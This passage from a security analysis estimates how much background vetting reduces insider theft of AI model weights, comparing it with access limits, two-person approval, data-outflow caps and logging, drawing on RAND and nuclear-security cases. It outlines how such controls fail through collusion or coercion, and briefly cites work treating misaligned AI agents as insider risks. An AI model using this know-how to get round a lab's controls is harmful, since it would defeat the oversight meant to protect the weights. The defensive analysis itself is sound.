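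How much such offers help a lab depends on the form they take. If the government checked names against its intelligence files, it might expose a planted applicant whom a commercial firm would clear. It would probably find little about anyone else, since FBI name checks rarely turned up anything new in Carney's study. The lab would also need to know what a match meant, and agencies are often reluctant to explain their matches.

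If the government sponsored security clearances instead, labs would get the full investigation and continuous vetting, but normally only for staff who are citizens. The government could run a name check on anyone who agreed to it, including noncitizens.

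## How much credit a lab's security plan should give to vetting

A lab can't measure how much protection it gets from vetting, but it has to assume some figure when it decides how many people may copy the model weights and how closely to watch them. A planner can work out a rough figure from three estimates:

- f is the share of future offenders who already show a detectable sign when they apply, such as a false identity or a hidden tie to a foreign service.
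- s is the share of those people whom vetting stops.
- c is the share of the other offenders, who had nothing to find at hiring, whom later checks catch before they do harm.

The share of insider risk that vetting removes is then:

risk removed = f × s + (1 − f) × c

Suppose f is 0.2, s is 0.5 and c is 0.1, and 100 people would betray their employers if nobody vetted them. Twenty of them show a warning sign when they apply, and vetting stops ten of those. The other 80 show none, and later checks catch eight of them in time. Vetting therefore prevents 18 of the 100 betrayals.

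The formula ignores the ten people who showed a sign and got through anyway. If later checks caught a tenth of them too, the total would be 19, which makes no practical difference when the inputs are this rough. What a planner counts towards c matters more. It should cover checks on the person, such as record checks, repeat interviews and reports from colleagues. Software that watches file transfers needs its own line in the plan, because including it here would count the same alarm twice.

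### Choosing the three numbers

No study has measured f, s or c, so these values are judgements.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, offenders with a sign at hiring | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| s, share of those whom vetting stops | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| c, share of the others caught before harm | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Risk removed | 3% | 18% | 45% |

The range for f comes from the public record of American spies, which suggests that 5% to 30% would have looked unacceptable when they joined.

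The evidence on how often employers act on adverse information is mixed. In 1979 American agencies approved four out of five people with adverse information, and the Defense Intelligence Agency kept Ana Montes after learning that she had lied. But an employer would probably reject almost anyone it found using a false name.

The values for c are low because public accounts describe no case in which continuous vetting caught a spy or a leaker. The CIA's polygraph did produce a lead on Harold Nicholson, but more than a year after he began selling secrets. The high value assumes that colleagues report worrying behaviour and managers act on it, which did not happen with Jack Teixeira.

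A range from 3% to 45% is very wide, but more than half of the risk remains even at the top of it. Changing one input at a time, with the other two at their middle values, shows which one matters most:

| Input changed | Risk removed at its low value | Risk removed at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| f | 12% | 22% |
| s | 12% | 24% |
| c | 12% | 34% |

The later checks matter most because most future offenders have nothing for an investigation to find when they join. Raising c by ten percentage points removes another 8% of the risk, while raising s by the same amount removes another 2%. A lab that can afford only one improvement should therefore spend on noticing and following up problems among existing staff rather than on longer investigations of applicants.

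There is some reason to think a lab could raise c. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a study of people who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. Supervisors or colleagues had already noticed worrying behaviour in 97% of them, and 92% of the attacks followed a setback at work such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. These figures don't give a value for c, because saboteurs are probably easier to spot than spies and plenty of loyal people also get demoted, but they suggest that colleagues often notice warning signs before the security team does. For the same reason, *No Dark Corners* (Catrantzos, 2010) argues that whole teams should watch for trouble instead of leaving it to security staff.

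### The loyal people affected

Suppose a lab vets 2,000 people and refuses 170 of them, or 8.5%, which was the CIA's denial rate in 2015. With the middle values, the checks at hiring stop 10% of future offenders. The number of loyal people the lab refuses for each offender it stops then depends on how common offenders are.

| Share who would offend within ten years | Future offenders among the 2,000 | Offenders stopped at hiring | Loyal people refused per offender stopped |
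|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 0.14 | 0.014 | About 12,000 |
| 1 in 1,400 | 1.4 | 0.14 | About 1,200 |
| 1 in 140 | 14 | 1.4 | About 120 |

The top row uses the rough rate of spying among Americans with Top Secret clearances. A lab's rate could be higher, especially if the count includes theft for a competitor, but nobody has measured it. Some of the 170 would have been poor employees for other reasons, so refusing them is not a loss.

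Later checks also affect loyal people. At the government's recent rate of 1.13 new alerts per 100 people per quarter, a lab with 2,000 staff would have about 90 alerts a year to review, nearly all about people who will never steal anything.

Limiting strict vetting to the people who handle the weights would reduce this harm. With 20 such jobs, a refusal rate of 8.5% would exclude about two people, and the lab could still employ both in other work.

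### What limits on access achieve

Suppose 200 of a lab's 2,000 staff can copy the weights, and the lab cuts that number to 20. If all 200 were equally likely to steal them, the cut would remove 90% of the risk from people with that access.

The real figure would be lower, because a foreign service would concentrate on the remaining 20 people. If that made each of them four times as likely to turn, the cut would still remove 60% of the risk, more than three times the middle estimate of what vetting removes.

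Twenty is also the limit that RAND (2024) gives for level 3 on its five-level scale, the first level meant to stop insiders. RAND would allow up to 50 people to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 to run their own code on them through a system that restricts how much data comes out. Some of the experts it consulted thought that weights could not be secure unless access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Software that lets researchers use a model without being able to copy it makes it easier to limit access to the weights without stopping research.

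Under two-person approval, an employee can't copy the weights without a colleague's agreement, so a thief needs an accomplice or a careless approver. Bunn and Sagan report that conspiracies made up about 10% of the insider crimes in one database, so a planner should not assume that the rule stops more than about 90% of thefts. It will stop fewer if approvers do favors for colleagues, as a Google employee did by scanning Linwei Ding's badge for him. If approvers check properly only half the time, the rule stops about 45%.

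These pessimistic values give a rough comparison for every 100 weight thefts that insiders would otherwise commit:

| Measures in place | Thefts that still succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Vetting only | 82 |
| Copying limited to 20 people | 40 |
| Copying limited to 20 people, with two-person approval | 22 |
| Both limits and vetting | 18 |

Vetting prevents 18 thefts when it is the only measure, but only four when added to the other two. The table uses middle values for vetting and pessimistic values for the access limits, so it probably overstates vetting's relative value.

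The table leaves out logging because its value depends on who reads the logs. RAND asks labs at security level 2 and above to record every sensitive action in a log that staff can add to but not edit. The log helps investigators afterwards and may deter a thief who knows about it. It can stop a theft in progress only if someone reacts in time, and Google did not notice Ding's uploads for about 19 months.

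People can also learn to ignore alarms that go off too often. In 2012 three protesters got through four fences at Y-12, an American site that stores weapons-grade uranium. According to Bunn and Sagan, a new detection system there had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and nobody checked the alarms until the protesters had been hammering on the building for some time.

### When vetting fails, or several controls fail together

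Access limits still work when vetting has failed because they don't depend on knowing who is disloyal. A planted employee with a perfect file can't copy the weights unless they are one of the 20 people with access, and even then they need someone else's approval.

However, the table multiplies the effects of several controls, which assumes that they fail independently, and they often don't. In 2004, thieves stole about £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves took both managers' families hostage, and the managers helped them. No background check could have predicted this, and the two-person rule failed because the same thieves coerced both managers.

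A planner can allow for this with a rough calculation. Suppose 1 in 1,000 approvers would help a thief. If the two approvers were independent, the chance that both would help is 1 in a million. If there is a 10% chance that whoever controls one also controls the other, the chance that both would help rises to about 1 in 10,000. That is 100 times higher than the independent estimate, but still a tenth of the risk of relying on one approver.

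Vetting and two-person approval can also fail together because both depend on judging people. A spy might recommend a friend for a job, and the friend might pass the same checks and then approve a copy at the spy's request. The people who run the controls are a particular risk. Bunn and Sagan report that guards committed 41% of the insider thefts in a database of guarded non-nuclear sites, and Nathan Laatsch worked in an insider-threat unit. A lab should therefore have someone outside the security team review what its log administrators do.

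A limit on how much data can leave a system doesn't depend on anyone's loyalty in the same way. In one of RAND's examples, approved researchers can run any code on the weights, but each may take out only 1 gigabyte a month, and the lab allows at most 50 such accounts. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes in a compressed form that still performs well. One dishonest researcher would need about 42 years to take it all, and 50 working together would need ten months.

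RAND warns that part of a model may be useful to a thief, so a lab should set the limit well below the figure this arithmetic gives. Anyone who can change the limit is also a weak point. At level 4, RAND therefore wants the limit enforced by hardware, such as cables that can carry only a little data.

RAND defines "independent security layers" as defences that should each hold even if all the others have failed. It asks for two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. By that definition, vetting could hardly count as a layer, because it can't stop a trusted employee who changes sides.

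### Why a clean record proves little

A year without incidents among 1,000 vetted people is weak evidence that a lab's vetting works. If each person has a chance r of causing an incident that year, the chance of no incidents is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.003. The lab can therefore be 95% confident only that the yearly rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

That is a weak assurance, because the estimated rate of spying among people with Top Secret clearances is more than 400 times lower, at about 1 in 140,000 a year. A lab with 1,000 staff would need about 420 years without an incident to show that its own rate was that low. This also assumes that the lab would notice every incident. If it noticed only one in ten, the upper limit would be about 3 in 100.

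A longer clean record also wouldn't show that vetting was the reason. Suppose vetting halves each employee's risk of causing an incident over ten years, from 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 14,000. A lab with 1,000 staff would have a 93% chance of a decade without an incident if it vetted them and an 87% chance if it didn't.

A lab learns more from tests. RAND recommends giving employee credentials to an outside team and letting that team try to steal the model weights. A lab could similarly test its vetting by submitting fake applicants with false histories and counting how many pass.

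The staff who run the checks should not know which cases are tests. Bunn and Sagan describe how managers of the guard company at Y-12 told guards, up to three weeks before mock attacks, which buildings the attackers would target. The guards scored "outstanding" until 2003, and the exercises helped earn $2.2 million in bonuses.

### Rules that assume an insider

Bunn, of Harvard, and Sagan, of Stanford, wrote their guide for nuclear sites, where a single theft could be catastrophic. They list reliance on background checks among the ten common mistakes because the checks often miss signs of trouble and because trustworthy employees can change or be coerced. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had worked there for many years. Bunn and Sagan still want employers to screen staff, but they also advise protecting against insider theft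 even where managers believe everyone is trustworthy.

American law takes the same approach to nuclear power plants. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* (1973) requires plants to be able to withstand "an internal threat" and outside attackers who have help from an insider. The insider may help actively, for example by disabling alarms, or passively, by supplying information.

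Nuclear plants must assume this even though they also have to vet their staff. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* obliges each plant to run an insider mitigation programme that monitors people's trustworthiness and adds several layers of defence in case the monitoring fails. Only people whose duties require it may enter sensitive areas unescorted. If there is a credible threat, everyone in a vital area, such as the control room, must stay in sight of another person.

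Sharif Mobley's case shows why the extra layers matter. Between 2002 and 2008 he worked at five American nuclear plants, where he called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required colleagues to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of those union members did. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. Vetting and reporting had both failed, but he never had unescorted access to the plants' vital areas.

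An AI lab can adopt the same rule. When its planners assess whether one employee could take the weights, they should give vetting no credit. If an employee could, the lab needs tighter access limits, however good its background checks are. Once no employee could do it alone, the planners can treat the 18% as a margin of safety.

A lab should also consider what two or three insiders could take together. Bunn and Sagan found that many nuclear security systems plan for only one insider, and in a survey of nuclear security experts, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Yet in 1998 a group of insiders tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian weapons plant.

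### What vetting is good for

Vetting works best against people who have something to hide when they apply, such as a false identity or a tie to a foreign intelligence service that a government agency already knows about. An agency can check a name for the lab only if the lab has established who the applicant is, so any help from government depends on ordinary identity checks.

Vetting also helps a lab choose the 20 people who may copy the weights. RAND recommends background checks for all staff at level 3, and extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. California's rules on notice and permission are much easier to follow for 20 people than for 2,000.

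Vetting and other insider-risk programmes were designed for people and do not cover AI agents with staff-like access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government should close this gap.

### The case for more credit

There are good arguments that 18% is too low. The estimate of f comes from spies who had passed government vetting, so it leaves out nearly everyone whom vetting rejected or deterred. A lab with weaker checks might also attract more applicants who already secretly work for someone else, and Anthropic has reported approaches from people using false identities. If half of a lab's future offenders showed a detectable sign at hiring, the middle values for s and c would give 30%.

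Deterrence would raise the figure further. If vetting persuaded a quarter of would-be offenders not to apply and removed 18% of the remaining risk, the total reduction would be about 39%. The quarter is a guess. It is probably too high for the many offenders who have no plan to betray anyone when they apply, and it could be too low for planted candidates.

PERSEREC based its guide for employers on the premise that screening, monitoring and helping disgruntled staff together reduce a wide range of insider threats, including espionage. That is plausible, and it fits the formula, in which the later steps account for most of the reduction in risk. It supports a higher c more than longer checks on applicants.

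The case for vetting is strongest for training methods, because staff can leave with them in their heads however strictly a lab limits copying. Experts consulted for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), ranked human spying as the most serious threat to such knowledge.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, which means dividing the work so that no employee knows all of it. A planted researcher would then learn about only one area. But AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so strict divisions would slow their work. For the highest level of protection, they also describe travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and on-site living quarters.

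Few labs would accept those costs, so vetting has to provide a larger share of the protection for methods than for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would start screening new staff at level 3, and at level 5 would let only people with a security clearance or an equivalent check see certain methods. They call this a "more direct (though still imperfect)" defence against planted employees than compartmentalisation, and note that some of the strictest measures may need government help.

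The 18% estimate applies to methods as well as weights, because it depends on the people, not on what they take. A lab can remove most of the remaining 82% of the risk to weights by limiting who can copy them and how fast data can leave. For methods, it can only divide the knowledge among staff, watch for people collecting documents outside their own work, and accept that some of the risk will remain.
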